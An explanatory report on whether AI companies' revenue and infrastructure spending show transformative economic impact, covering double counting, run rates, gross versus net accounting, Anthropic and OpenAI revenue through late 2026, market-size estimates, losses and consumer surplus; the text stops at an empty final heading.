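# AI company revenue and infrastructure spending as evidence of transformative economic impact

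## What is being measured, and what would it be evidence of?

People who argue about how far AI will change the economy often point to what AI companies earn and what they and their suppliers spend on data centers, which house the specialized chips that train and run AI models. Both sums are large and growing fast. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026), a newsletter from the research group Epoch AI, puts the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at an annual rate of about $105 billion by August 2026. They are the two biggest frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models. The research firm Exponential View estimates that cloud companies will spend roughly $848 billion on buildings, servers and other long-lived assets in 2026, according to a summary of its work in The Business Engineer's *The Shape of The AI Economy*.

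Some people take AI companies' revenue and infrastructure spending as an early sign of transformative economic impact, meaning a change in output and work on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. Others see an important technology spreading at the usual pace, or a speculative boom. To judge between these views, it helps to know whose money the figures include and how many times the same money is counted.

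### One payment, several revenues

Suppose a customer pays $100 to Cursor, a maker of AI software for programmers. Cursor pays about $60 of that to a frontier developer to use its models, and the developer pays about $30 to rent computers from a cloud company. The cloud company may be a hyperscaler, one of the largest operators of cloud data centers (chiefly Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta), or a neocloud, a younger company such as CoreWeave that rents out AI chips and often borrows heavily to buy them. Each company books what it receives as revenue, so the three revenues add up to $190, although the customer paid only $100. The Business Engineer explains that Exponential View avoids this double counting by including only what each company keeps: $40 at Cursor, $30 at the developer and $30 at the cloud company.

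If the cloud company also spent $10 of its $30 on electricity, the naive total would rise to $200, though the customer would still have paid only $100. Chips work differently, because the cloud company buys them up front and then uses them for years. Azeem Azhar, Exponential View's founder, therefore leaves chip purchases out of the total, as he says in The Intangible Economy's *Full Transcript*. DeLong's *Exponential View Has an Informed View of the Money Flows* cites figures showing that customers spent about $30 billion on generative AI in the first quarter of 2026, while the chip designer Nvidia took in $81.6 billion. Some of those chips will still be earning money years from now, so the gap between the two figures is not a loss for the quarter.

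Double counting is also a practical problem. When Dubach put together an industry total in *Reconciling Enterprise AI Revenue*, the overlap between Microsoft and OpenAI alone came to $11 billion.

Catalyst's *Follow the Money* separates two outside sources of money for the AI industry: end-user revenue, which the people and firms that use AI pay, and investment. Money from investors can then become another company's revenue. Quartz (2026) reported from leaked accounts that OpenAI paid Microsoft $17.2 billion in 2025. OpenAI's own revenue that year was $13.07 billion, a figure that Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* takes from the same accounts. OpenAI could not have covered that bill from its sales, so part of what Microsoft booked as revenue reflects the confidence of OpenAI's investors rather than demand from its users.

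In circular financing, a supplier funds a customer, which spends the money on the supplier's products. Microsoft, for example, provided part of its roughly $13 billion investment in OpenAI as credits for its own cloud service, and OpenAI spent them. Catalyst describes this practice as neither fraudulent nor unusual, as long as nobody uses the resulting revenue to mislead new investors.

Even a careful total can mix users' payments with AI developers' own spending. DeLong describes the $30 billion as payments by users, but Azhar says the estimate also includes what developers spend on cloud capacity to train their models. That probably explains much of why data-center operators kept 75% of the total ($22.5 billion), compared with 30% in the Cursor example.

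### Terms from the accounts

The rest of the argument uses a few accounting terms. The Anthropic examples below use figures from *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026). *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* takes those figures from the prospectus Anthropic filed in October 2026 before a planned public share sale. The other examples are invented.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Run rate, or annualized revenue | Recent revenue multiplied up to a year | A company that sells $1 billion in a month has a run rate of $12 billion |
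| Recognized revenue | Revenue booked in the accounts for a past period | Anthropic booked $16.3 billion for the first half of 2026 |
| Gross and net revenue | Sales through a partner, before and after the partner's share | A customer pays $100 and the partner keeps $20: gross revenue is $100, net revenue $80 |
| Capital expenditure (capex) | Spending on long-lived assets | A cloud company buys $60 million of chips |
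| Depreciation | The yearly cost charged as an asset wears out or becomes obsolete | Those chips, if they last six years, cost $10 million a year |
| Free cash flow | Cash from operations minus capital expenditure | Anthropic, first half of 2026: $3.93 billion minus $0.48 billion leaves $3.45 billion |

Run rate causes the most confusion. Evans (2026) describes Anthropic's version as the last 28 days of revenue multiplied by 13. For a company growing this fast, the result is far higher than the revenue it has booked. Anthropic's run rate reached $65 billion at the end of July, according to Axios' *Anthropic's revenue run rate reportedly surpasses $65 billion pre-IPO* (2026). The company booked $16.3 billion in the half-year that ended a month earlier. Both numbers can be right, but a run rate matches the next year's revenue only if sales continue at the pace of the last few weeks, and customers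 can cut back.

The difference between gross and net revenue matters because Anthropic and OpenAI use different methods. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026) reports that Anthropic books the full price of sales through cloud partners and lists the partner's cut as an expense, while OpenAI books only its own share of some such sales. The method depends on whether the developer counts as the principal, which controls the sale and is responsible for the product, or as an agent for another party, and two companies with the same business can judge this differently.

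Depreciation depends on a guess about how long chips stay useful. *The AI Infrastructure Revenue Gap* (Kshirsagar and Chen, 2026) estimates one to three years, while companies write the chips off over five or six. Over two years instead of six, the $60 million of chips in the table would cost $30 million a year instead of $10 million, which might turn a profitable data center into a loss-making one. Exponential View leans toward a longer life because one eight-year-old Nvidia chip model still earns a healthy rent.

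Anthropic's free cash flow also needs careful interpretation. Its capital expenditure was tiny because other companies built most of the data centers it uses. Anthropic pays to use them as an operating expense, $5.6 billion for computing in the second quarter alone, while the construction spending appears in the cloud companies' accounts. The headline profit or loss is also of limited use as evidence. Anthropic reported a loss of $80 billion for the same half-year, but most of it was a non-cash charge for the changed value of notes that convert into shares.

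### Three readings, two questions

You and Bye lay out the case for early transformation without fully endorsing it. Technology companies normally grow along an S-curve, starting slowly, speeding up, then levelling off as their products mature and their markets fill. If AI developers' revenue keeps multiplying instead, AI may be "defying gravity", on its way to automating the whole economy. The proposed mechanism is a loop in which better AI brings in more revenue, revenue buys more computing power, and computing power makes better AI. People who expect AI to take over AI research think this loop will speed up sharply. Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, reports that Jack Clark, a cofounder of Anthropic, has put a 60% chance on AI being able to improve itself by 2028.

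The normal technology view comes from Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton. The name is slightly misleading, since they compare AI to electricity and expect profound effects. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) argues that these effects will be gradual even if AI's abilities keep improving quickly, because people, firms and laws adapt slowly. Narayanan's slides, *AI as Normal Technology*, give the timescale as decades.

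Those who see a speculative boom distrust the revenue itself. DSHR's Blog (2026) argues that demand is huge because developers sell below cost, and that they lose money on a subscriber who uses even a quarter of the allowance. Others point to circular financing. Fortune (2025) described how money Nvidia invested in CoreWeave had returned to Nvidia as chip sales. Nvidia had also agreed to rent about 10,000 of its own chips from Lambda, another neocloud, which had bought them with a loan secured by the chips. The Algorithmic Bridge's *The State of AI, 2026* (2026) argues that AI is still too unreliable to justify its price in the uses that matter most, though it accepts that current run rates could still become stable profits.

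Evans is not persuaded by the harsher versions of this criticism. He notes that inventing revenue would be securities fraud, and that developers already charge more for running their models than it costs to run them. That doesn't refute the complaint about subscriptions, since a company can make money on average and still lose it on heavy users.

These three readings don't all answer the same question. Early transformation and normal technology are claims about what AI will do to the economy, while the boom reading is mostly about whether investors will get their money back. Thompson observes that bubbles are themselves a normal part of new technology, with the railroads as an example. So a person can hold the boom reading together with either of the others, and the two questions allow four combinations of answers:

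- AI transforms the economy and investors profit, because the owners of chips and models keep a good share of the gains.
- AI transforms the economy and investors lose, because competition pushes prices down and the gains go to users.
- AI falls short of transformation and investors profit anyway, from a large but ordinary industry.
- AI falls short and investors lose.

The middle two combinations are easy to overlook. Evans gives mobile data as an example of investors losing out on something hugely useful. Traffic has grown more than 1,500-fold in 15 years and the networks earn about a trillion dollars a year, yet their share prices have been flat for decades because other companies built the valuable things on top. Mobile data is only a partial example of the second combination, since it didn't remake the economy on the scale of the Industrial Revolution, but it does show that a technology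 can be very useful and still give its investors poor returns.

A company can profit from AI infrastructure through a good contract, even if the wider economy doesn't change. SpaceX had put about $26 billion into the data centers that serve its AI customers, and Azhar estimates that payments from Anthropic alone would cover that in 21 months. That depends on Anthropic continuing to pay, and Cape Fear Advisors note that either side can cancel on 90 days' notice.

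### Where revenue sits between capability and impact

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the process from invention to impact into four stages, and Narayanan gives an example and a measure for each. First, researchers develop a capability, such as a large language model, and test it on benchmarks. Second, a company turns it into a product, such as a code editor, and experiments can show whether the product helps people work. Third, early adopters start using it, and surveys can count them. The last stage is adaptation, when organizations, laws and habits change to suit the technology, and economic statistics don't move much until then. Different things slow each stage. Products have to be reliable as well as capable, users have to learn, and firms have to reorganize, as factories did before they benefited from electric power.

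Revenue isn't on Narayanan's list of measures, but it belongs around the beginning of adoption, since it starts when somebody buys a product. It is better evidence of use than a count of people with access, because a paying customer has at least decided that the product is worth something. Narayanan and Kapoor complain that commentators confuse access with diffusion, the spread of a technology through firms and households. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of its users used them on any given day.

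A firm can buy AI for every employee and go on working as before. Narayanan cites early estimates that 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours, raising labor productivity by less than one percentage point. DeLong also questions whether customers are paying because AI is useful to them now or because they want to be ready for later versions that will be, which can't be determined from revenue alone.

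Revenue can also understate an impact. Between 1880 and 1920, electric light became about 99.97% cheaper, and the direct effect on measured GDP was close to zero, according to The Business Engineer. If AI's price falls the same way, users could gain a great deal that never appears in anyone's sales.

### When a figure counts as evidence

A figure supports one reading over another only if it is more likely under the first than under the second. Being impressive isn't enough.

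The probabilities in this example are invented. A reader thinks there is a 20% chance that early transformation is right and an 80% chance that AI is a normal technology. The reader also thinks the developers' revenue has a 60% chance of tripling in a year under early transformation and a 30% chance under normal technology. Then revenue triples. Out of 100 possible worlds, transformation is under way in 20, and revenue triples in 12 of those. AI is a normal technology in the other 80, and revenue triples in 24 of those. Transformation is therefore under way in 12 of the 36 worlds where revenue triples, so the reader's 20% should rise to 33%.

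If a tripling of revenue raises the reader's estimate, a failure to triple must lower it. With the same probabilities, that failure would have lowered the estimate from 20% to 12.5%. Vaguer news changes the estimate very little. If the report were only that revenue had grown, with chances of 95% and 90% under the two readings, the estimate would rise from 20% to about 21%.

It is hard to say how much revenue growth the normal technology view allows. Narayanan and Kapoor say that a new breakthrough in capability shouldn't count against their view, since they never predicted that progress would stop. That defense partly applies to revenue too, because revenue comes early in their chain. But it has a limit, because slow adoption is central to their view and customers can't spend without limit on something they have barely adopted. You and Bye point out that a new industry earning more than $10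 trillion a year would by itself have a dramatic effect on the world. Somewhere between today's revenue and that figure, rapid growth stops being compatible with slow diffusion. Narayanan and Kapoor decline to write dated scenarios, so other people have to guess where that point lies, and much of the disagreement is about where to put it.

Capital expenditure is weaker evidence on this question. It shows what the builders expect, and they would spend heavily whether transformation were coming or they were caught up in a boom. Another increase in a cloud company's budget therefore does little to show which is happening.

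## How much do AI companies earn, and how fast is it growing?

At the end of October 2026, Anthropic was earning at a rate of about $81 billion a year and OpenAI at about $50 billion. OpenAI first reached $1 billion in 2023, when Anthropic's sales were still tiny.

### OpenAI and Anthropic since 2023

Nearly all the figures from these years are run rates. OpenAI has not yet published accounts, and Anthropic first published its own in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus described above. The table is in billions of dollars, and an asterisk marks a number calculated from others. OpenAI counts some partner sales net while Anthropic counts them gross, so the totals mix two methods.

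| Date | Measure | OpenAI (net) | Anthropic (gross) | Together (mixed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2023 | Run rate | 1 (reached during the year) | 0.09 (January 2024) | under 2.5* |
| End of 2024 | Run rate | – | 1 | under 7.5* |
| August 2025 | Run rate | 13 | over 5 | over 18* |
| Whole of 2025 | Recognized | 13.1 | 4.6 | 17.7* |
| End of 2025 | Run rate | 21* | 9 | 30 |
| Early in the second quarter of 2026 | Run rate | – | 30 | – |
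| Late May 2026 | Run rate | – | 47 | – |
| August 2026 | Run rate | over 40 | 65 (end of July) | 105 |
| End of September 2026 | Run rate | 50 | 71* | 121* |
| End of October 2026 | Run rate | 50* | 81 | 131* |
| End of November 2026 | Run rate | 50 | – | – |

OpenAI's run rates up to August 2026 and the combined totals of $30 billion and $105 billion come from You and Bye. OpenAI's November figure is from EconoTimes' *OpenAI's Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026). Anthropic's earlier figures come from InterCapital's *Meet the father of Claude*, a funding announcement by Anthropic (2025) and Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*. Anthropic's July figure is less certain than the rest because Reuters' *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (2026) attributes it to one person familiar with the matter.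 The October figure is more certain because Anthropic reported it in an amended prospectus, according to Ehsan's *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped* (2026). Ehsan also calculated the September figure.

Part of Anthropic's growth came from catching up with OpenAI and then overtaking it, which is why You and Bye prefer to combine the two companies' revenue. By their figures, combined revenue tripled in 2024 and more than quadrupled in 2025. It then grew 3.5-fold in the first eight months of 2026, from $30 billion to $105 billion. The annualized growth rate therefore rose over this period, although growth usually slows as companies get bigger.

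You and Bye suggest one possible reason revenue growth accelerated in early 2026: coding agents (AI systems that carry out programming tasks on their own) may have crossed a threshold of usefulness around the time Anthropic released Opus 4.5 in late 2025. Something similar happened with ChatGPT. OpenAI earned at most tens of millions of dollars a year from GPT-3, then reached its first $1 billion with ChatGPT and GPT-4. Growth then slowed, with revenue tripling the next year. If coding agents follow the same pattern, the acceleration of early 2026 will fade unless AI crosses another threshold soon.

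Anthropic's booked revenue is a steadier record than its run rate. Sacra's company profile, *Anthropic*, has most of the numbers from the amended prospectus. Cape Fear Advisors report revenue for the last quarter of 2024, and Parekh's *AI* (2026) reports it for the first quarter of 2025.

| Quarter | Anthropic's recognized revenue, gross ($ billion) | Added since the previous quarter | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
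| Q4 2024 | 0.197 | – | – |
| Q1 2025 | 0.376 | 0.18 | 91% |
| Q2 2025 | 0.787* | 0.41 | 109% |
| Q3 2025 | 1.382 | 0.60 | 76% |
| Q4 2025 | 2.040* | 0.66 | 48% |
| Q1 2026 | 4.731 | 2.69 | 132% |
| Q2 2026 | 11.555 | 6.82 | 144% |
| Q3 2026 | 16.956 | 5.40 | 47% |

Anthropic's revenue over the last three quarters totaled $33.2 billion, 13 times its revenue in the same months of 2025, according to AP's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). Some of that revenue may not recur, because Anthropic estimates that 5% to 7% of its revenue this year came from customers it later found breaking its usage rules (Nolan, *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, 2026). On $33.2 billion, that is roughly $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion.

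### Has any company grown this fast before?

You and Bye judge that both developers are growing about as fast as any company of their size ever has, or faster. They add that technology companies with more than $1 billion of revenue almost never double it in a year. Anthropic's revenue run rate was about $1 billion at the start of 2025, and it grew ninefold by December.

The best-known precedents for such fast growth are from the pandemic. Zoom, the video-call company, roughly quadrupled its revenue in the year to January 2021, to about $2.7 billion. Moderna's revenue rose from about $0.8 billion in 2020 to $18.5 billion in 2021, when it began selling its Covid vaccine in quantity. Moderna grew faster than Anthropic did in 2025 and reached a higher level of revenue. But two years after its surge, Zoom was growing by single-digit percentages, and by 2023 Moderna's revenue had fallen below $7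 billion.

So extreme growth at a scale of billions has happened before without leading to anything further. But Zoom and Moderna met a sudden need that people expected to pass, whereas companies' demand for new software has no equally obvious end. Anthropic's revenue has also already risen higher than Moderna's did, from $4.6 billion in all of 2025 to $33.2 billion in nine months.

Cape Fear Advisors compared Anthropic with six American technology companies that have passed $1 trillion in value, including Amazon, Google and Facebook. Growth at all six had settled into a clear pattern by the time they went public, but Anthropic's had not. Over the six full quarters covered by its prospectus, Anthropic's quarterly growth fell from 109% to 48% and then rose to 144%.

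### How OpenAI's $70 billion became $50 billion

Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported on September 29 that OpenAI's run rate was close to $70 billion. Nine days later, Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, put it at $50 billion and attributed the difference to accounting rather than lost sales. The higher figure came from information for investors who wanted to compare OpenAI with Anthropic. It included all partner sales at their gross value, as Anthropic's figures do, while OpenAI normally counts some of them net.

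The correction also casts doubt on how fast OpenAI grew over the summer. According to the September report, its run rate had risen more than 70% since the start of July. A 70% rise to $70 billion implies a starting figure of about $41 billion, close to the "over $40 billion" that You and Bye give for August. If the starting figure used OpenAI's normal method and the final one used Anthropic's, most of the 70% came from the change in accounting, and the real increase was from about $40 billion to $50 billion, which would still be good for one quarter. True growth may be higher, since sales to businesses more than doubled according to the same report.

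The two companies' revenue should be compared on the same basis, either gross or net. The $70 billion figure already puts OpenAI's on a gross basis. Putting both on a net basis requires a guess about how much of the price Amazon, Google and Microsoft keep on sales through their marketplaces, which Parekh reports brought in 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026. The 20% and 30% in this table are invented for illustration, and the amounts are run rates in billions of dollars.

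| Basis, end of September 2026 | OpenAI | Anthropic | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| As each company counts | 50 | 71 | 121 |
| Both gross | almost 70 | 71 | about 140 |
| Both net, if partners keep 20% | 50 | 64 | 114 |
| Both net, if partners keep 30% | 50 | 61 | 111 |

On a gross basis, the two companies were nearly level at the end of September, despite figures of $71 billion and $50 billion. The same customer payments could produce a combined total anywhere from about $110 billion to $140 billion, depending on whether revenue is counted gross or net.

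Gross revenue is arguably the better measure of economic impact because it is closer to what users spend on AI, while net revenue is more useful for judging what a developer has left to pay its bills. Any conversion between the two is provisional. Parekh notes that reports conflict on how OpenAI books its partner sales, and OpenAI's prospectus, which should settle the matter, will probably not appear until 2027. In late November Parekh was still using the higher figure, comparing Anthropic's $81 billion with an OpenAI run rate heading for about $70 billion.

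### The autumn slowdown

Anthropic's revenue rose 47% in the third quarter to $16.96 billion, and most of that increase came from growth that had happened before August. Its annualized run rate at the end of July was $65 billion, or about $16.3 billion over three months. If Anthropic had held that pace for the whole quarter, it would have earned only about $0.7 billion less than it did.

Blodget (2026), in *Anthropic's growth just flattened (really)*, made this argument in mid-October, using an early report of $16.8 billion for the quarter. He also noticed that Anthropic had met investors without giving them a run rate for September, and guessed that the number was unimpressive. Ehsan's later estimate of $71 billion supports his guess. By that estimate, the run rate grew about 9% over August and September combined, after growing 38% over the previous two months.

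Why growth slowed is less clear. Blodget's possible explanations include a quiet summer, a shortage of computing power that would have kept Anthropic from serving every customer, and weaker growth in demand, perhaps because companies were using cheaper Chinese models for some work. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts more weight on competition. Users disliked several of Anthropic's models from this period, while OpenAI's Astra impressed them. If competition is the main reason, some of the missing growth went to a rival and is weak evidence about overall demand for AI.

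Price cuts also slowed growth. Anthropic estimated that they reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, according to Sacra. Adding that back would lift the quarter's growth from 47% to about 52%. The shortage explanation has some support too. Anthropic spent $5 billion on expensive short-term computing during the quarter, which a company with spare capacity would have little reason to do. But the extra computing should have let it serve more customers, so a shortage probably doesn't explain all of the slowdown.

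In *Madness and mayhem*, Azhar (2026) argues that Anthropic's growth returned to the market rate after an unusually fast quarter, rather than stalling. He puts its quarterly growth at 45%, down from 147%. Revenue across the AI industry had grown 4.2-fold in a year, or about 43% a quarter.

Anthropic's history gives him some support, since it grew 48% in the last quarter of 2025, almost the same rate as in the third quarter of 2026. But his reply compares whole quarters, so it doesn't address Blodget's point about what happened within the latest one. The market average is also an imperfect benchmark, because Anthropic's own surge helped raise it.

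The October figure supports both sides. Anthropic's run rate rose 14% in one month, from about $71 billion to $81 billion, so the flat period was short. Mowshowitz had expected growth to pick up again in the fourth quarter. But from the end of July to the end of October, the run rate grew only 25%, well below the 43% that Azhar gives for the market.

One good month is weak evidence of sustained growth. Anthropic calculates its revenue run rate using usage fees from only 28 days, as Ehsan explains. Usage brings in 79% of its revenue, so a busy four weeks can change the run rate. Anthropic also warns in its filing that growth in its run rate will slow, possibly sharply.

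OpenAI's pause came later. Its run rate was about $50 billion at the end of both September and November, and EconoTimes reports that its quarterly performance was nearly 20% below the company's own projections. The two developers slowed at different times, so it helps to combine their figures. Their combined run rate rose from $105 billion in the summer to about $131 billion by the end of October, which is growth of roughly 8% a month, compared with about 20% a month in the first seven months of the year.

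Growth has slowed markedly but is still very fast. At 8% a month, revenue grows about 2.4 times in a year. The combined run rate at the end of October was already 4.4 times its level at the start of 2026, so growth for the whole year will at least match 2025's unless revenue falls in the last two months. The slowdown mainly affects forecasts. Cape Fear Advisors put Anthropic's revenue over the following year at about $82 billion if the slowdown continues, and at $193 billion or more at any of the growth rates they measured from the original filing. The October run rate is already close to $82 billion, so growth would have to stop almost completely for revenue to be that low.

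### How large is the whole market?

OpenAI and Anthropic are the biggest sellers of AI models, but customers also pay cloud companies, smaller developers and makers of AI software. Azhar puts the industry's revenue at $188 billion for the twelve months to October 2026 and its current pace at $345 billion a year. If these figures follow Exponential View's usual method, they avoid double counting but include developers' spending on training, so they are somewhat higher than revenue from end users.

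The estimate is at least consistent with Exponential View's earlier work. Working back from $345 billion at 43% growth a quarter gives about $31 billion for the first quarter of 2026, and the firm had estimated about $30 billion.

Dubach examined several other estimates that the press treats as the size of the AI market, and the largest is 40 times the smallest.

| Estimate | Amount | Period | What it counts |
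|---|---|---|---|
| Menlo Ventures | $37 billion | 2025 | Generative AI that businesses in the United States knowingly bought |
| Dubach, strict version | $63–73 billion | As of May 2026 | Revenue that companies confirm in filings or executives state in dollars |
| Dubach, broad version | $100–135 billion | As of May 2026 | Disclosed sales of 68 suppliers, including run rates of private companies |
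| IDC | $307 billion | 2025 | AI software, services and hardware sold together, without consumer devices |
| Exponential View | $345 billion | Run rate, October 2026 | What each company in the chain keeps |
| Gartner | $1,478 billion | 2025 forecast | AI spending of all kinds, including the full price of devices with an AI feature |

Devices explain much of the gap between the two highest estimates, Gartner's and IDC's. Gartner counts the full price of a $1,200 phone with an AI camera filter, while IDC counts none of it. Gartner's total includes $389 billion for devices and another $268 billion for servers. IDC includes consulting work and resellers' margins, which AI suppliers don't record as revenue. Menlo's estimate is the lowest. It surveyed 495 technology buyers at American companies about their generative AI budgets, so it missed consumers, other countries and older kinds of AI.

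Dubach's reconciliation of these numbers is useful but rough. It subtracts items worth about $1.09 trillion to get from Gartner's total to IDC's, but the gap is $1.17 trillion. The unexplained $80 billion is larger than the strict estimate of the entire market.

The date of an estimate matters nearly as much as its scope. If revenue grew 4.2 times in the year to October 2026, Exponential View's measure would have been only about $82 billion a year earlier. Its $345 billion figure exceeds Menlo's $37 billion mostly because it has a different date and uses a wider definition, and there may be little disagreement about the underlying sales.

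Dubach recommends the strict figure for lenders, who need revenue that will show up in accounts, and Gartner's figure for judging whether AI is changing the economy, reasoning that people did spend the money. The second recommendation is hard to accept because Gartner's own analyst concedes that buyers don't choose a device for its AI, and most of them would have bought a phone anyway. Exponential View's total is a better measure of what people and firms pay for AI itself, even though it includes some training costs.

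Companies disclose too little to establish how much they earn from AI or how fast that revenue is growing. Of the 68 suppliers in Dubach's census, four reported AI revenue separately in official filings. All four sell chips or computing capacity, so much of their revenue comes from other companies in the AI supply chain. Large software companies such as Salesforce report little AI revenue so far. They may be earning more through ordinary subscriptions, but outsiders can't see how much.

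### Profits and losses

Anthropic lost $42 billion in 2025, about nine times its revenue. Dina (2026) reports in *'We must pay Google the difference'* that $34 billion of the loss was a non-cash accounting charge. This was presumably the same kind of charge that dominates the company's 2026 results.

Those charges come largely from notes that investors can exchange for shares. If a note converts into 1% of a company worth $10 billion, it is worth $100 million. If the company's value rises to $50 billion, the note is worth $500 million, and the company records a $400 million loss because it owes the note to an investor. Anthropic's valuation rose from $61.5 billion in March 2025 to $965 billion in May 2026, according to Sacra. The resulting charges made up $94 billion of the $104 billion it lost in the first nine months of 2026.

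Without the charge, Anthropic's 2025 loss was about $8 billion, still more than its revenue. The company's operating result, which excludes these notes and other financing items, is a better measure of the business. Anthropic had an operating loss of $2.1 billion in the first half of 2025. In the first half of 2026, the loss fell to $693 million on far more revenue, with an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter.

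Parekh sets out where the money went in the first half of 2026. For every $100 of revenue, Anthropic spent:

- about $15 on serving paying customers
- $60 on research and development, including the computing that trains new models
- $23 on sales and marketing
- $6 on administration

Anthropic's costs come to about $104 for every $100 of revenue, down from $284 a year earlier. The part spent on serving customers fell from $88 to $15, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that developers sell AI for less than it costs to run, at least on average. The $15 is slightly too low, because it leaves out the cost of free users and the fees that cloud partners charge, which Anthropic counts under sales and marketing. Some analysts who include such costs put the margin in the low 60s instead of 85%. Even then, revenue more than covers the cost of providing the service, and the losses come from building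 the next model.

Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, attributes the loss to short-term computing, and computing costs did rise from 48 cents to 58 cents per dollar of revenue. But Anthropic also recorded about $2 billion of charges for matching donations. Without those charges, it would have made an operating profit of roughly $1.4 billion, so the return to a loss is weaker evidence of financial trouble than it appears.

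Anthropic's cash flow looks more favorable. Its operations generated $6.6 billion in the first nine months of 2026, after using $2 billion in the same months of 2025. Mowshowitz notes that the company had raised $141 billion from investors and still held $131 billion of it. Most of the large computing bills are still to come.

OpenAI's losses are harder to measure because its accounts are not public. In the leaked figures for 2025, payments to Microsoft alone exceed revenue by about $4 billion. That gap isn't the same as a loss, because Microsoft had funded some of the computing with credits and a payment can cover more than one year's costs. But the gap also excludes salaries and payments to all other suppliers.

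## What does customers' spending say about the value they get?

Many customers get far more from AI than they pay for and some get less, depending on who they are and what they use it for.

### Who pays, and for what

Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses that pay by usage. In the first nine months of 2026, usage fees brought in $26.3 billion and subscriptions $6.9 billion, according to Sacra. The subscription figure includes some business spending, since firms also buy subscriptions for their staff. OpenAI has depended more on consumers. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that consumers supplied about 70% of OpenAI's annualized revenue, although only about 5% of ChatGPT's 800 million users paid.

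About 11,900 of Anthropic's roughly 40 million customers each spent at least $100,000 over the year to September 2026, and together they supplied 74% of its revenue. They spent an average of $2.2 million each, while the other customers averaged about $230. Parekh notes that only about 950 customers had reached $100,000 a year earlier. Rijo reports that about 250 now spend more than $10 million.

The five largest customers supplied about 25% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Their share was 21% in the third quarter, which implies about 29% in the first half, so the dependence on them seems to be easing. In 2025, two unnamed customers each supplied 12%, according to the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, which relayed a Reuters report. Some investors guessed that they were Cursor and GitHub Copilot, another tool for programmers. Both products offer models from several developers,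 so their makers could move their spending easily. Spellbook, a maker of legal software, moved much of its model spending to OpenAI after Anthropic entered its market, according to Sacra.

The share of revenue that comes from coding is less certain. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, passed a run rate of $2.5 billion in February 2026, according to Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money*. Galileo Research (2026) puts the whole company's run rate at $14 billion that month, which would make Claude Code about 18% of the total. Coding's full share must be higher, because programmers also use Anthropic's models through products such as Cursor. In the Menlo Ventures survey of American technology buyers, Anthropic had 54% of business spending on coding models and 40% of spending on language models generally. Menlo is an investor in Anthropic, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*.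 Outside coding, business users still spend little. Those on Anthropic's enterprise plan average less than $75 a month, according to Rijo (2026), in *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*.

The best evidence that customers are satisfied is that they come back and spend more. Anthropic's net revenue retention is about 900%, so for every $100 that customers spent a year ago, the same group now spends about $900, including those who cut back or left. Its quarterly revenue grew about twelvefold over the same year. If the two figures cover comparable customers and periods, about three quarters of today's revenue comes from customers Anthropic already had a year ago. Such a large share would be surprising if most of them had only been experimenting.

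But an average like this can be high even when many customers have left. If ten customers each spend $100, then nine leave and the tenth raises its spending to $9,000, retention is 900%.

Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that many of Anthropic's customers can reduce or end their use with little or no notice. At the end of September, the company had $13.8 billion of future revenue under contract, less than it had earned in the previous three months. Customers' freedom to leave is a risk for investors, but it makes their spending better evidence of value, because those who stay probably think the product is worth the price.

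### The value that buyers keep

Consumer surplus is the difference between what a product is worth to its buyers and what they pay for it. In a hypothetical example, suppose four people are willing to pay different amounts for an AI subscription, and its price falls from $20 a month to $10.

| Person | Monthly worth to them | Surplus at $20 | Surplus at $10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | $100 | $80 | $90 |
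| Ben | $40 | $20 | $30 |
| Cleo | $20 | $0 | $10 |
| Dev | $12 | doesn't buy | $2 |
| Total surplus | | $100 | $132 |
| Seller's revenue | | $60 | $40 |

The lower price brings in a new user and makes everyone better off, but revenue falls by a third. If the seller gave the product away, revenue would be zero and the surplus would be $172.

Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson tried to measure this surplus in *AI's Overlooked $97 Billion Contribution to the Economy* (2025). They asked Americans to choose between keeping generative AI for a month and giving it up for a sum of money. Users wanted about $98 on average, which comes to about $97 billion for 2024 across roughly 82 million adult users. At the end of that year, OpenAI and Anthropic had combined annualized revenue of less than $7.5 billion worldwide.

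The estimate is rough. It leaves out what businesses gain, and it may be too high because people usually ask for more money to give something up than they would pay to get it, and some would value a particular chatbot less if they remembered they could switch to another. But even if the true surplus was a quarter of the estimate, it was still more than three times the two developers' revenue.

History also suggests that sellers keep little of the value they create. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004) that innovators captured about 2.2% of the total gains from their innovations between 1948 and 2001. Competitors copied the innovations, prices fell, and consumers got most of the rest.

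Nordhaus's 2.2% figure is for profits above a normal return on investment, so it can't be used to estimate AI's total value from revenue, which also has to cover costs. Dividing OpenAI and Anthropic's combined run rate of $131 billion by 2.2% gives about $6 trillion a year, but this is not a valid estimate for that reason. The calculation can't be done with Anthropic's profits either, because the company made an operating loss over the first nine months of 2026. Nordhaus's finding does support the weaker conclusion that low profits for AI developers would be compatible with large benefits for everyone else.

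### How falling prices affect revenue

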